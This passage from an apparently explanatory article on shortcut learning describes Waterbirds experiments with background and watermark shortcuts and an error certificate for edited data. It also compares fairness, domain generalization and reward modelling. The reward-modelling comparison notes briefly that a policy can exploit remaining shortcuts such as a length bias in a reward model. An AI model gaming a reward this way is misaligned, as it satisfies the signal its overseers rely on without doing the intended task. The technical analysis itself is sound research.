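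In this model, removing another shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, but it can lower accuracy on other groups. Consistent with this, balancing UrbanCars by background raised accuracy from 28% to 57% on pictures where both cues were wrong, but lowered it on pictures where only the object was wrong. The model also implies that designers needn't remove every shortcut, because the classifier is right on every group once the core feature outweighs the remaining shortcuts combined.

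Alavi tested this on a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second shortcut, by training on pictures with randomly swapped backgrounds, watermarks or both.

| Randomized in training | Accuracy with a misleading watermark | Accuracy with a misleading background | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 97.3% | 91.9% | 66.5% |
| Background | 93.5% | not reported | 93.4% |
| Watermark | not reported | 86.2% | 85.8% |
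| Both | not reported | not reported | 98.2% |

In a harder test with eight shortcuts, randomizing four of them lowered accuracy by 42 points on pictures where only the other four were misleading. So protecting a model against known shortcuts doesn't protect it against the ones its designers missed. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* makes the related criticism that the usual tests mainly confirm that a model avoids known shortcuts.

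The edits also have to be correct. When 5% of the edited pictures showed the wrong kind of bird but kept the old label, worst-group accuracy with randomized backgrounds fell from 93.4% to 63.4%.

Alavi also derives a certificate for any trained model, based on how often an edit changes its prediction. Leaving out allowances for sampling error, it states that

error on edited data ≤ error on ordinary data + (share of edits that change the prediction) / (1 − share of faulty edits)

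where a manual check of some edits supplies an upper limit on the share of faulty ones. The certificate held in all 20 tests on the watermarked birds, but it was loose, allowing errors of 8% to 9% when the true rate was below 2%. It assumes that faulty edits are no more common for some kinds of picture than for others. It doesn't cover shortcuts that nobody thought to edit, or groups in which a shortcut always points the wrong way.

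### The three fields compared

Fairness, domain generalization and reward modelling use many of the same methods, but the guarantees differ because different things change after training. Reward modelling is the hardest case because the policy can exploit any shortcut that remains. Projecting out a length direction just before a linear last layer guarantees that moving any response's representation along that direction won't change its reward, but the guarantee doesn't cover other information about length in the representation.

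| | Fairness | Domain generalization | Reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who names the feature? | Legislators or designers | Usually nobody; differences between environments have to reveal it | Developers who have noticed a bias, such as one toward length |
| What changes after training? | The applicants or patients, and how common each label is in each group | The environment, and with it the shortcut's link to the label | The responses, as training changes the policy |
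| Does anyone adapt? | Sometimes, as when applicants learn what a model favors | Usually not | Yes, the policy trains on the reward |
| What can a proof promise? | Equal approval rates, or equal error rates among people with the same label | A predictor that uses only features whose link to the label is stable | A reward that doesn't respond to the removed direction |
| Under which assumption? | Decisions use only the representation, and its independence from the attribute still holds in use | The training environments vary every shortcut, and the core feature's link to the label stays the same | The reward depends only on the edited representation; avoiding reward hacking also requires that no other shortcut pays |
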